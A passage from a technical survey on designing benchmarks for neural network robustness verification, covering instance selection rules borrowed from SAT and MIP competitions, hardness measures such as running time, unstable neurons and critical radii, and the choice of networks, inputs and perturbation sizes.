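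The proportion of satisfiable instances also matters. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists 169 instances as satisfiable, 169 as unsatisfiable and 62 as unknown. AE-Kissat-MAB won overall and on the satisfiable instances, but CaDiCaL won on the unsatisfiable ones, so a different mix might have changed the overall winner.

The Pseudo-Boolean Competition, which covers problems with linear constraints on yes-or-no variables, has a simpler procedure. CRIL, the French laboratory that hosts the contest, sets out the 2026 rules in *Benchmarks selection*. The organisers group similar instances into domains and draw the same number at random from each (10 or 15, depending on the track). No submitter can supply more than 5% of the total.

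The organisers also decided to limit easy instances to 20%. Running every solver on every instance to find the easy ones would have taken too much computation, so they chose a few solvers to represent the rest. In the track for yes-or-no questions, they started with the solver that had solved the most instances in 2025 (406). They then added the one that solved the most of the remaining instances (34), and the one that solved the most of those still unsolved (9). To avoid judging only by the best solvers, they also included the two lowest-ranked general-purpose ones. An instance counted as easy if all the chosen solvers finished it within 60 seconds. Of the 20,906 instances available in this track, 7,430 (36%) were easy, so the organisers aimed for 3 easy and 12 harder instances per domain.

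CRIL acknowledges that the organisers didn't check the hardness of instances submitted in 2026, and that their duplicate check compares files, so it misses a copy with renamed variables. Still, anyone can repeat the draw using the published program and random seed. Because instances are drawn at random from groups of known size, an analyst could also weight the results to approximate those for the whole pool.

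### What is known about real optimisation problems

Weighting can at best make a benchmark match the pool its instances came from. To judge whether that pool resembles real use, designers need to know what problems people solve. Van der Blom, Deist and colleagues (2020) asked researchers and practitioners to describe their problems by answering up to 51 questions each in *Identifying Properties of Real-World Optimisation Problems through a Questionnaire*. They had 45 responses after removing duplicates and errors.

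Many of the surveyed problems had constraints, took a long time to evaluate, or allowed only a limited number of evaluations. Respondents rarely knew the best possible solution. For several problems, checking one candidate solution took more than a day, whereas two simulation-based benchmarks that van der Blom and colleagues reviewed took between a few seconds and 20 minutes. The survey was useful for finding features that benchmarks lack.

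The survey can't supply the proportions that a representative benchmark needs. Many respondents were direct contacts of the researchers, 25 of the 45 problems came from engineering, and van der Blom and colleagues say the results are not representative. The sample is also too small, since even in a random sample of 45, a share near one half would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. In the previous section's invented example, a shift of five points changed the winner.

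A questionnaire also collects the characteristics of respondents' problems, whereas König and colleagues define representativeness by hardness. Measuring hardness would require obtaining the problems and running solvers on them. A service like NEOS is a better example to follow in this respect, because it receives the actual instances and can record how long they take to solve.

### What transfers to verification

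Designers of verification benchmarks can adopt much of this directly. Limits on sources, random draws within families, and a published script and seed require only a record of where each instance came from, and hardness classes need only running times from a varied group of verifiers. CRIL's way of choosing that group would suit verification because it includes solvers that succeed where the best one fails.

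Some of these selection rules need changes before they suit verifier benchmarks. Designers should classify sat and unsat instances separately, because a quick search settles many of the sat ones. Duplicate checks need to compare more than files, because reordering a network's hidden neurons changes the file but not the function. MIPLIB drops most instances on which solvers give inconsistent answers, which are often due to rounding. In verification, a disagreement may mean that a verifier has "proved" something false, so the instance is worth investigating. The SAT Competition can catch such errors because solvers must supply a checkable proof with each unsat answer, but verifiers usually don't provide one.

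Discarding instances that nobody can solve makes ranking easier, but users encounter such instances too. MIPLIB keeps them in a larger collection. A verification benchmark that did the same could report how common they are without spending most of its computing time on them.

Clustering by features, MIPLIB's balance constraints and instance space analysis are harder to transfer to verification because they rely on instance features. Hoos and colleagues could use 54 existing features for SAT, and MIPLIB had 105 for MIP, but verification had no comparable set until recently. One could write a ReLU network's robustness problem as a MIP and compute MIPLIB's features, though these would partly describe the translation. The fields already overlap somewhat. CRIL's list of new instances in the 2025 Pseudo-Boolean Competition includes problems of finding the smallest input change that makes a binarised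 neural network, whose weights take only two values, misclassify.

MIPLIB's practice of simplifying instances before measuring them is especially relevant here. If the toy network's input is x0 = 1 and ε = 0.5, x stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so one neuron is always on, the other is always off, and nothing remains to split. The same network at x0 = 0 has two unstable neurons. Network size is identical for both instances, but designers can tell them apart using a feature computed after a quick round of interval bounds. When designers lack good features, they can use families as a rough substitute, as CRIL does with domains, and draw instances at random within each family.

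## What makes an instance hard and how hardness is measured

A designer can sample instances at random within families without measuring their hardness, but needs a measure to ensure a wide range of hardness. The usual measure is running time, the number of seconds a verifier takes to solve an instance. Researchers have also looked for properties of instances that explain or predict running time, such as the number of unstable neurons or the gap between the perturbation radius and the radius at which robustness fails.

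### Running time

Running time is easy to record, and users care about it. Its main drawback is that it can't be measured past the time limit. With a limit of ten minutes, an instance that needs eleven minutes and one that needs eleven years both count as timeouts.

These timeouts can make up most of the data. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran three verifiers for up to 600 seconds on each of 500 instances from a small network for CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs. Each verifier solved between 176 and 193 instances, but only 11 to 15 of them after the first ten seconds. Nearly every instance was either solved within ten seconds or not solved at all, so a benchmark designer would have had very few instances of medium difficulty to choose from.

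Very short times are also hard to interpret, because much of the time may be overhead. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists an easy sat instance that α,β-CROWN solved in 0.05 seconds, nnenum in 0.59 and PeregriNN in 5.18. On an unsat instance from the same family, nnenum took 0.29 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 1.12. Differences this small are weak evidence of how hard the instances are. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the organisers tried to correct for overhead by running each tool on trivial networks and subtracting its shortest time from all its results.

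Some verifiers stop early without a conclusive answer, so a short run doesn't always mean an easy instance. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), which tested verifiers with a 900-second limit, almost a third of the inconclusive results and nearly all the wrong answers came within the first seconds. Designers should therefore use running times only from runs that end in a correct answer, and record the other outcomes separately.

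### The same instance can be easy for one verifier and hard for another

On the toy network at ε = 0.8, a verifier with interval bounds has to split to prove robustness, while one with linear bounds does not.

On real networks, one change to a verifier can greatly increase verification time. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) wrote robustness verification as a mixed integer program in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image on one MNIST network. When they replaced the range of each neuron's input, from l to u, with a symmetric range from −M to M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average rose to 4,598 seconds, about 1,300 times as long, for the same network, images and radius. The median number of subproblems also rose, from 0 to 105, so counting subproblems instead of seconds removes the effect of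 the hardware but not of the method.

Which of two families is harder can depend on the verifier. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on MNIST_fc, a family of fully connected digit classifiers, and oval21, a family of convolutional image classifiers. Each verifier had six minutes per instance on the same 32-core server. The server put α,β-CROWN, which normally relies on a graphics processor, at a disadvantage.

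| Verifier | MNIST_fc, solved of 90 | oval21, solved of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 41 (46%) | 15 (50%) |
| Marabou | 38 (42%) | 20 (67%) |
| NeuralSAT | 35 (39%) | 18 (60%) |
| PyRAT | 47 (52%) | 8 (27%) |
| nnenum | 37 (41%) | 3 (10%) |

The oval21 family is the easier one when hardness is measured with Marabou but the harder one when it is measured with PyRAT. Keeping each verifier's times is therefore better than averaging them into one number. The fastest time shows whether any of the verifiers can solve an instance, and the differences between times show whether the instance is useful for comparing the verifiers.

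### Network size and unstable neurons

Tjeng and colleagues found that a network's size was a poor guide to how hard it was to verify, even though larger networks have more neurons to split. The table shows their averages for five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the network's worst-case error, whereas adversarial training teaches the network to classify adversarial examples correctly.

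| Network | Neurons | Unstable | Classes ruled out | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Fully connected, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, certified | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

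The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, but one took almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The slower one also had more than four times as many unstable neurons. The large network has ten times as many neurons as either small network, yet it took only a third as long to verify as the slower one.

The number of unstable neurons only partly explains verification time. The 500-neuron network had slightly fewer of them than the large network but took nearly seven times as long to verify. Tjeng and colleagues point to another factor, the number of classes the verifier can rule out in advance. It can ignore a class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class, but it could not rule out any classes for the 500-neuron network.

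Five network averages are too few to separate these two influences. The 312-second average for the 500-neuron network is also an underestimate, because about 16% of the images were still undecided at the 20-minute time limit.

### The Difficulty Profile

Troxell and colleagues designed their Difficulty Profile to describe hardness without running a verifier. It consists of five numbers, which they estimate from interval bounds and from a set S of points sampled in the box B_ε(x0), some uniformly and others with a bias towards the boundary.

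The minimum margin is the lowest margin at any sample point:

M = min μ(x_i) over all x_i in S

A small positive M suggests that the network is close to failing, and a negative M means that sampling has found a counterexample. The samples may miss the worst point, so M can be higher than the true minimum, and a positive M does not prove that the network is robust.

The relative gap measures how loose the interval bounds are. If L is the interval lower bound on the margin and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, then

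G = (M − L) / (|M| + η)

When M is positive and η is ignored, G is below 1 exactly when L is positive, which means interval bounds alone prove robustness. A larger G means the verifier has to do more to close the gap.

The unstable fraction U is the fraction of all neurons that are unstable according to interval bounds. For smooth activation functions, which have no on and off states, Troxell and colleagues count a neuron as unstable if its slope changes by more than a set threshold over its range.

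Local-region complexity, A, concerns the number of different linear pieces that make up the margin inside the box. Ideally, one would find the smallest number of regions such that a linear function approximates the margin closely on each. That is impractical, so Troxell and colleagues use gradients. The gradient of the margin lists its slope with respect to each input value. They compute it at every sample point, divide it by the steepest slope in the box, round each entry to a grid of width τ, and count the distinct results:

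A = log(number of distinct rounded gradients)

To justify this, they prove that for a smooth margin the logarithm of the ideal number of regions is at most d · log(1 + √(2b/τ)), where d is the number of input values and b measures how much the gradient can vary across the box relative to the steepest slope. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that A is close to the ideal value. A also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of samples, however many pieces the network has.

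The effective gradient dimension estimates how many input values the margin depends on. For a gradient g with entries g_i, it is

d_eff = the average over S of (Σ|g_i|)² / (Σ g_i² + η)

For example, d_eff is 1 for a gradient of (1, 0, 0, 0) and 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1). If d_eff is low, a verifier may be able to isolate the sensitive inputs quickly by splitting.

For the toy network, with samples that include the ends of the interval, the profile is:

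| ε | M | G | U | A | d_eff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 1 | log 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | log 2 | 1 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 6 | 1 | log 2 | 1 |

Only M and G differ between the rows. G is highest at ε = 1.2, but a simple search finds a counterexample there, so G indicates hardness only when M is positive. Even then, it does so mainly for verifiers whose bounds resemble intervals. At ε = 0.8, for example, G is 4, but linear bounds prove robustness at once. A profile that ignores the verifier therefore cannot assign this instance a hardness that is right for both interval and linear bounds.

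#### How the profile relates to timeouts

Troxell and colleagues compared the profile with the five verifiers' results on 345 instances. They had constructed 225 of these to be provably robust, and the other 120 were the MNIST_fc and oval21 instances. For each component, they calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen timeout has a higher value than a randomly chosen solved instance. An AUC of 0.5 means the component doesn't help distinguish timeouts from solved instances.

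They found that hardness depends on how the components combine. For example, the unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when d_eff was small. In one constructed family, A was zero and d_eff was close to zero, but verifiers still slowed down or timed out as G grew, so loose bounds alone can make an instance hard.

The AUC pools instances from very different families, so a component could score well just by indicating which family an instance belongs to, without distinguishing hard from easy instances within it. A designer who samples within families would need the AUC for each family. Troxell and colleagues do not claim that the profile captures everything that affects running time.

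They also tried 22 other features and dropped them:

| Main reason | Features |
| --- | --- |
| Reflects size rather than hardness | Numbers of parameters, layers and nonlinear neurons |
| Depends on the scale of the network's scores | Raw interval gap, size of the gradient, absolute error of a linear approximation |
| Noisy or loose estimate | Steepest local slope, its ratio to the margin, curvature, variation of the gradient, maximum gradient dimension |
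| Weak or mixed signal | Average margin, relative error of a linear approximation, ratio of the margin to its expected linear change |
| A kept component covers it | Interval lower bound, number of unstable neurons, number of activation patterns, gradient concentration |
| Redundant, unstable or hard to interpret | Four combinations of components |

Some of these choices are debatable. Comparing M between networks can mislead because M also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes M ten times larger but leaves the network's answers unchanged. Using the fraction of unstable neurons instead of their number also loses information. In the results of Tjeng and colleagues, about 14% of the neurons (55) were unstable in the 400-neuron network and 11% (546) in the slower of the small convolutional networks, yet the convolutional network took 37 times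 as long.

#### What the profile reveals about two existing families

On MNIST_fc, the last 16 of the 90 instances have a G of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest. Troxell and colleagues infer that loose bounds are the main obstacle there. G can also be large because M is close to zero, so a designer should check both G and M before concluding that the network needs tighter bounds.

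On oval21, at most two of the five verifiers could prove each of instances 10 to 16. All seven instances have a d_eff above 1,000, more than twice the highest value on MNIST_fc, which suggests that the margin is sensitive to many inputs at once. But d_eff can't exceed the number of input values. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so no MNIST instance could reach 1,000, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Part of the difference between the families therefore comes from image size. Comparing these seven instances with others on images of the same size would be a better test.

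### The distance to the critical radius

Every correctly classified input has a largest radius at which the network remains robust. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) calls this radius the critical ε, written ε*. For the toy network at x0 = 0, this radius is 1.

If a network is robust at one radius, it is robust at every smaller one, so a binary search can locate ε*. Timeouts complicate the search because they don't show which half of the remaining range to discard. Bosman and colleagues therefore test several radii in parallel. They can cancel runs at smaller radii when a verifier proves robustness, and runs at larger radii when it finds a counterexample. With two parallel runs and 200 possible radii, the search needed about 12 runs and just under two hours per image on 12 MNIST networks.

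#### Why instances near the critical radius are hard

Just below ε*, the minimum margin is close to zero, so even a slightly loose bound falls below zero and fails to prove robustness. In the toy network, the minimum margin is 1 − ε. To prove robustness, a verifier's lower bound must be within 0.2 of the true minimum at ε = 0.8, but within 0.01 at ε = 0.99.

Just above the critical radius ε*, counterexamples exist but may be rare. Tjeng and colleagues found that projected gradient descent was far more likely to miss a counterexample when the nearest one was almost ε away from the input. Instances can therefore be hard on both sides of ε*.

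Troxell and colleagues tested this effect with small polynomial networks, in which neurons raise their input to a power. They placed each input 0.02 from a known point on the decision boundary, then ran α,β-CROWN with a 300-second limit at radii approaching that distance.

| ε | Solved | Mean time, solved instances | Mean time, all instances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.015 | 5 of 5 | 7.9 s | 7.9 s |
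| 0.019 | 4 of 5 | 6.6 s | 66.7 s |
| 0.0199 | 1 of 5 | 7.9 s | 249.0 s |

With only five instances per row, the exact rates are uncertain. But the solved instances took about as long in the last row as in the first, so a designer who left out the timeouts would see no increase in hardness. The mean over all instances does rise, by an amount that depends on the time limit.

#### How critical radii vary between inputs

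Bosman and colleagues call the spread of ε* over many inputs a robustness distribution. For 11 of their 12 MNIST networks, a statistical test didn't reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of ε* follows a bell curve. They used at most 100 test images per network, so the test could have missed modest deviations.

The distribution of critical radii determines how many hard instances a fixed radius produces. Suppose, for example, that a network's critical radii are log-normal, with a median of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in their natural logarithms. At ε = 0.04, about 28% of the inputs have a critical radius within a factor of 1.2 of ε. At ε = 0.012, only about 2% do, so the same images and network give a much easier set.

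The radius also changes the balance of sat and unsat instances. Bosman and colleagues found that one network was robust on all of its training images at ε = 0.012 but on only 49% at ε = 0.04. For another network, these figures were 93% and 66%.

A designer can't measure ε* on one network and reuse it for the rest. Bosman and colleagues ranked the same images by ε* on different networks and compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For test images, the correlation averaged 0.39 over pairs of networks and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. Hardness therefore depends on the combination of image and network, so using the same images for every network doesn't make the instances equally hard.

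The main practical problem is that ε* is hardest to measure on the hardest instances. A timeout or memory error can leave the designer with only a range for ε*, between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest at which a counterexample was found. Bosman and colleagues found that this happened for 5% of test images on one ordinary MNIST network, 31% and 35% on two adversarially trained versions, and every image on some convolutional networks.

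These results also suggest that more robust networks aren't always harder to verify. Adversarial training increased the number of timeouts, but a small convolutional network became quicker to verify after training with DiffAI, which uses bounds on the network's behaviour. Similarly, Tjeng and colleagues' certified convolutional network was much faster to verify than their adversarially trained network of the same design.

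### Predicting running time from features

If features could predict running time accurately, designers could estimate the hardness of a large pool of instances and run verifiers on only a small part of it. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) uses an early, narrow version of this idea. Its method covers a large set of input changes in several steps and uses the times of earlier steps to predict how long the next will take.

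Kaulen and colleagues tried to predict whether a verifier would time out. They ran α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval on up to 11 sets of instances. Some of the features they used for prediction described the instance at the start of the run, including the network's margin on the original input, the lowest margin found by an adversarial attack, the initial bounds and the number of unstable neurons. Others described the progress of branch and bound, such as the number of subproblems and the current lower bound. Every ten seconds, the method applied a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and stopped the run if the forest predicted a timeout with more than 99% confidence.

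Among the instances still running after ten seconds, the method identified 84% of the timeouts on average and wrongly stopped 5% of the instances that the verifier would have solved. It cut total running time by 64%. On the oval21 instances, α,β-CROWN took 7.6 hours instead of 50.5 and solved 207 instead of 210.

Predicting the actual running time was harder. Kaulen and colleagues made one prediction after ten seconds and scored it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For α,β-CROWN, R² was 0.88 on one fully connected MNIST network but −0.13 on the small CIFAR-10 network described earlier, where few instances finished between ten seconds and the limit. The rank correlations were 0.95 and 0.59, respectively. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the time predictions did not generalise well enough to be useful in practice.

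The most useful features described the progress of branch and bound. The number of unstable neurons had little influence. This does not necessarily contradict Tjeng and colleagues, who compared average times between networks, while each of Kaulen's models covered instances from a single network. The number of unstable neurons may help to explain why one network is harder than another, yet be of little use for predicting which of its images will be hard. Kaulen and colleagues also suggest that the number had little influence because it limits the depth of the full search tree, and the verifiers ran out of time long before exploring the whole tree.

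Prediction is of limited use to a benchmark designer because the best features become available only after a verifier has started, and each model was trained on one verifier's runs on one set of instances. A designer with a new network would first have to run the verifier on many of its instances to train a model. Measuring the rest could then take less compute, because the designer could stop runs that will almost certainly time out. The designer should label those instances as predicted timeouts, since the verifier would have solved some of them.

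## Matching real-world use: choosing networks, inputs and perturbation sizes

Running times show how hard the instances in a pool are, but not whether the pool resembles what users verify. To judge the resemblance, a designer has to decide which users' instances the benchmark should represent.

People who develop verifiers mostly test them on networks from earlier papers. People who train provably robust classifiers verify entire test sets, because they report the share of images they can prove robust. Engineers of safety-critical systems need evidence about one network, often for a regulator. These groups probably have different mixes of easy and hard instances, so a benchmark can be representative for one group but not the others.

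### What engineers and regulators verify

"Real-world use" most naturally means the instances that engineers verify, but few of these are public. One documented example is a project by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, which EASA summarises in *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023). They applied formal methods, which include verification, to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. They checked whether the network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. EASA recommends no specific tool and concludes that the tools need further development before they scale to more applications.

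In slides on the project, Cofer (2023) defines "robustness" differently, as the system's response to inputs near the boundary of its operational design domain, the range of conditions it was designed for. Most test images are probably not near that boundary. Collins Aerospace has also worked on verifying a network over its whole input space. In the method MathWorks describes, engineers divide a low-dimensional input space into regions, and the verifier tries to prove for each region that the network's error stays below a threshold.

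Regulators have not settled on a list of checks that a benchmark designer could copy. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, finding workable ways to show compliance still requires research in several areas. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026) describes ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning on board aircraft, as still in development. Designers therefore have examples of what engineers verify, but no records like those from NEOS for estimating how common each kind of instance is.

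### Networks from earlier verification papers

The 79 networks that König and colleagues took from published verification work are public, and results on them are easy to compare with earlier results. Bosman and colleagues add that using well-known networks limits the bias researchers introduce by choosing an architecture and training settings themselves.

This is circular evidence about use outside research, though, since networks enter the literature partly because verifiers can handle them. For example, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) includes all the competition families on which a proof-producing version of the verifier Marabou "reasonably scales". *SoundnessBench* (2024) uses moderately sized networks so that existing verifiers can handle them. That is sensible for a benchmark meant to expose wrong answers, but someone who later collects these networks as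 typical examples will underestimate how hard verification is.

The size of the error depends on how strongly researchers favour easy networks. Let W_h be the share of real instances in hardness group h, and let q_h be the probability that such an instance appears in the literature. The group's share of the published instances is then

W_h · q_h / Σ_k W_k · q_k

Suppose 60% of real instances are easy, and papers include 90% of the easy instances but only 15% of the others. Easy instances then make up 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 90% of the instances in papers. In the earlier invented example, verifier A beats B by 94% to 92.5% when 90% of instances are easy. At the true share of 60%, B beats A by 85% to 76%, assuming there are still four medium instances for every hard one. Collecting more networks from papers would not correct this bias.

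Researchers sometimes include networks that are very large for verification. The VGGNet16 family in VNN-COMP 2026 uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its instances perturb anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, so some may be manageable despite the network's size.

### Networks from applications

Application networks are closer to engineering use, but many of their instances don't test local robustness. The table lists five families that Ladner and colleagues describe.

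| Family | Instances | Task of the network | Property to prove | Local robustness? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collins RUL CNN | 62 | Estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component | The estimate stays within bounds, or moves in the right direction, when sensor readings change | In part, but for a number instead of a class |
| NN4Sys | 194 | Locate database records, estimate query sizes, choose video bitrates | The error is bounded, or a larger input gives a larger output | No |
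| safeNLP | 1,080 | Classify sentences sent to a chatbot | All points in a box around variants of a sentence get the same class | Yes, with a box fitted to each sentence |
| MetaRoom | 100 | Recognise indoor objects | A tiny camera movement doesn't change the class | Yes, with a separate range for each pixel |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | Advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | The advice is acceptable throughout a region of flight situations | No |

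Even the robustness instances in the Collins family differ from the usual image problem, because few inputs vary. The networks have 400 to 800 inputs, but only 2 to 16 of them change in the robustness properties, by 5% to 40%. A verifier can therefore split the box of allowed inputs instead of the neurons. Halving the range of every changing input gives 4 boxes for two inputs and 65,536 for sixteen, but it would give more than 10^900 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, so a benchmark made up only of images would hardly test its input splitting.

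Counterexamples also need more care in these families. safeNLP represents meaning-preserving variants of each sentence as lists of 30 numbers and uses the smallest box that contains them all. Some points in that box may not correspond to any sentence. MetaRoom uses the lowest and highest value of each pixel as the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. Its box lets pixels vary independently, so it includes images that no camera movement could produce. A sat answer may therefore rest on an input that could never occur, although an unsat answer still covers every real variation inside the box.

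The size of a benchmark family doesn't show how common its application is. The sentences in safeNLP account for 30% of the 3,618 instances in the 2026 competition because its proposers chose as many as the time budget allowed. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) recommends that proposers of application families describe the background in detail. The most useful detail for benchmark designers would be how often engineers check each property and on how many inputs.

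### Networks altered to suit the tools

Some of the competition's application networks are simplified versions of the originals. A learned index, one of the NN4Sys applications, normally consists of several small networks arranged in a tree, where the output of one stage selects the network for the next. Verifiers have difficulty with this selection step or don't support it, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead.

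The α,β-CROWN team made similar changes to two other families. They reduced their vision transformers, a type of image classifier, to two and three layers, cut the number of attention heads, and changed the type of normalisation. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For YOLO, which finds objects in images, they replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

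These changes make it possible to test verifiers on new kinds of network, but they can also make verification easier or harder. A smaller YOLO network is probably easier to verify than the original, while merging the stages of a learned index removes the switch but produces a larger network. A proof about the altered network also does not directly apply to the original. Even if no current verifier accepts the original, designers could publish it alongside the altered version and count it as unsupported. This would show readers how much of the application verifiers still cannot handle.

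Altered networks are only one way a benchmark can differ from an application. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that networks usually belong to larger systems with their own specifications. The cersyve family partly includes the rest of the system. It combines a safety certificate (a network that indicates whether a state is safe), the control policy and a model of the controlled system in one network, and requires a proof over the entire state space.

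### Networks trained to be provably robust

Certified training produces networks meant mainly to be locally robust. Their developers usually verify every test image at a fixed radius, so a benchmark designer can list all the instances and measure what share falls in each hardness group. On the six networks used for the Challenging Certified Training family, α,β-CROWN left 5% of 60,000 instances undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

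But this population represents research on certified training better than it represents deployed classifiers. The family's CIFAR-10 networks classify 84% to 85% of test images correctly when trained for ε = 2/255, but only about 57% when trained for ε = 8/255. Few engineers would accept 57% accuracy in exchange for provable robustness. Tjeng and colleagues found that certified training can also make networks quicker to verify, so results on these networks may overstate how well verifiers handle ordinary ones.

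The CORA family contains networks with the same architecture, trained on each of three data sets with ordinary training and with two methods intended to make verification easier. If a benchmark reports results separately for each training method, readers can use the results that match their own kind of network.

### Why one network per architecture is not enough

Two networks with the same architecture, data and training method can differ because of the random seed, the number that fixes random choices in training such as the starting weights. To measure how much this matters, Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in a NASA collection of Mars images. Within each group, only the seed differed. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST or 84%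 on the Mars images.

They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per instance, and counted the proofs. They also split the images in half and checked whether networks with many proofs on one half had many on the other. The table shows all three MNIST radii and three of the six Mars radii.

| Data | ε | Mean share proved | Standard deviation over seeds | Correlation between halves |
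| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

The accuracies of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, yet the share proved differed by as much as 83 points between the best and worst networks. This is partly because the share falls steeply around these radii. Raising ε from 0.007 to 0.008 lowers the mean share by 32 points. If one network's critical radii were all 12.5% smaller than another's, its share proved at ε = 0.007 would therefore be about 32 points lower.

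Because Le and Cao count a timeout as a missing proof, the spread combines differences in robustness with differences in how often their verifier times out. They also test only one small architecture with ordinary training. They compare the spread with the largest gains in 11 papers on provable robustness, which range from 2 to 10 points and are reported without confidence intervals. The comparison is a good reason to measure the spread in that field, but networks trained with other methods may vary less.

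For a benchmark designer, the main lesson is that extra images don't make up for having only one network. Suppose the designer wants to estimate the share of instances with a proof for an architecture like the MNIST one at ε = 0.007, and can afford 100 instances. Let s² be the variance between seeds and p the mean share. With m networks and n different images for each, the variance of the estimate is roughly

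s²/m + (p(1 − p) − s²)/(m · n)

With s = 0.289 and p = 0.543, the standard error is about 29 percentage points for one network with 100 images, but about 10 points for ten networks with ten images each, which is the same number of instances. Increasing the single network's images to 10,000 would still leave the error at 29 points.

Le and Cao used a single verifier, so their results don't show that the seed changes which verifier ranks first. It could, because the seed can change how many instances need a long search for a proof. The low correlations on some Mars radii suggest that a designer needs both more images and more seeds there, because a network that did well on one half often did not do well on the other. Additional seeds matter when a network represents all networks of its kind, but are unnecessary when the target is one deployed network, as with ACAS Xu.

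### Choosing the inputs

Most robustness instances start from test images. König and colleagues sampled 100 images per network, while Bosman and colleagues and Le and Cao used the first 100. Using the first images makes a study easy to repeat, but they are a random sample only if the test set is in random order. If about half of a network's instances are easy, an estimate of that share from 100 random images has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The traffic-sign family in VNN-COMP 2026 has only three images per network, each at five radii, which is far too few to estimate a network's mix of easy and hard instances.

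Designers usually remove images that the network misclassifies. If the property requires the correct class, such an image is already a counterexample, and running the network once settles the instance. Keeping these images would add many trivial sat instances for inaccurate networks. But if they are removed, the results describe only correctly classified images. One of the certified CIFAR-10 networks classifies 57.2% of test images correctly and is provably robust on 35.5%. After the misclassified images are removed, it is provably robust on 62% of the remaining images.

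In deployment, the correct class of an input may be unknown. An engineer can still ask whether the network gives the same answer, right or wrong, for all nearby inputs. For that question, a misclassified image is an ordinary instance, and it may be a hard one. Designers should therefore remove misclassified images only if users care about the correct class and know it.

A random test set also represents only the data its makers collected. On 12 fully connected MNIST networks, Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions of critical radii for training and test images, so for those networks it may matter little which set a designer uses. But both sets come from the same source. One network in the traffic-sign family classifies 96% of German signs correctly but only 88% of Belgian and 82% of Chinese signs, and all its robustness instances use German signs.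 A designer could sample images from each country to test whether the Belgian and Chinese signs are also harder to verify, since lower accuracy doesn't prove that they are. To represent the aviation engineers' idea of robustness, a designer would also need inputs near the edge of the intended conditions, which random sampling rarely provides.

### Where 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255 come from

Ordinary digital images store brightness in steps of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) credits Goodfellow and colleagues with the idea that a change smaller than one step cannot alter what an image shows.

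For 8-bit images, 1/255 is also the smallest radius at which the box around an image contains another 8-bit image. Apart from the original image, a proof at a smaller radius covers only inputs with values between the stored levels. At 1/255, each value can move one step up or down, so the box around a CIFAR-10 image can contain up to 3^3072 images, or more than 10^1,465. If Le and Cao's Mars radii refer to the scale from 0 to 1, even the largest is less than a quarter of a brightness step.

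The radii 2/255 and 8/255 are conventions that make results comparable, and are not based on measurements of the variation cameras produce. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes 8/255 as common for natural-image benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, but mainly uses 4/255 for biomedical images. The Challenging Certified Training family uses 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

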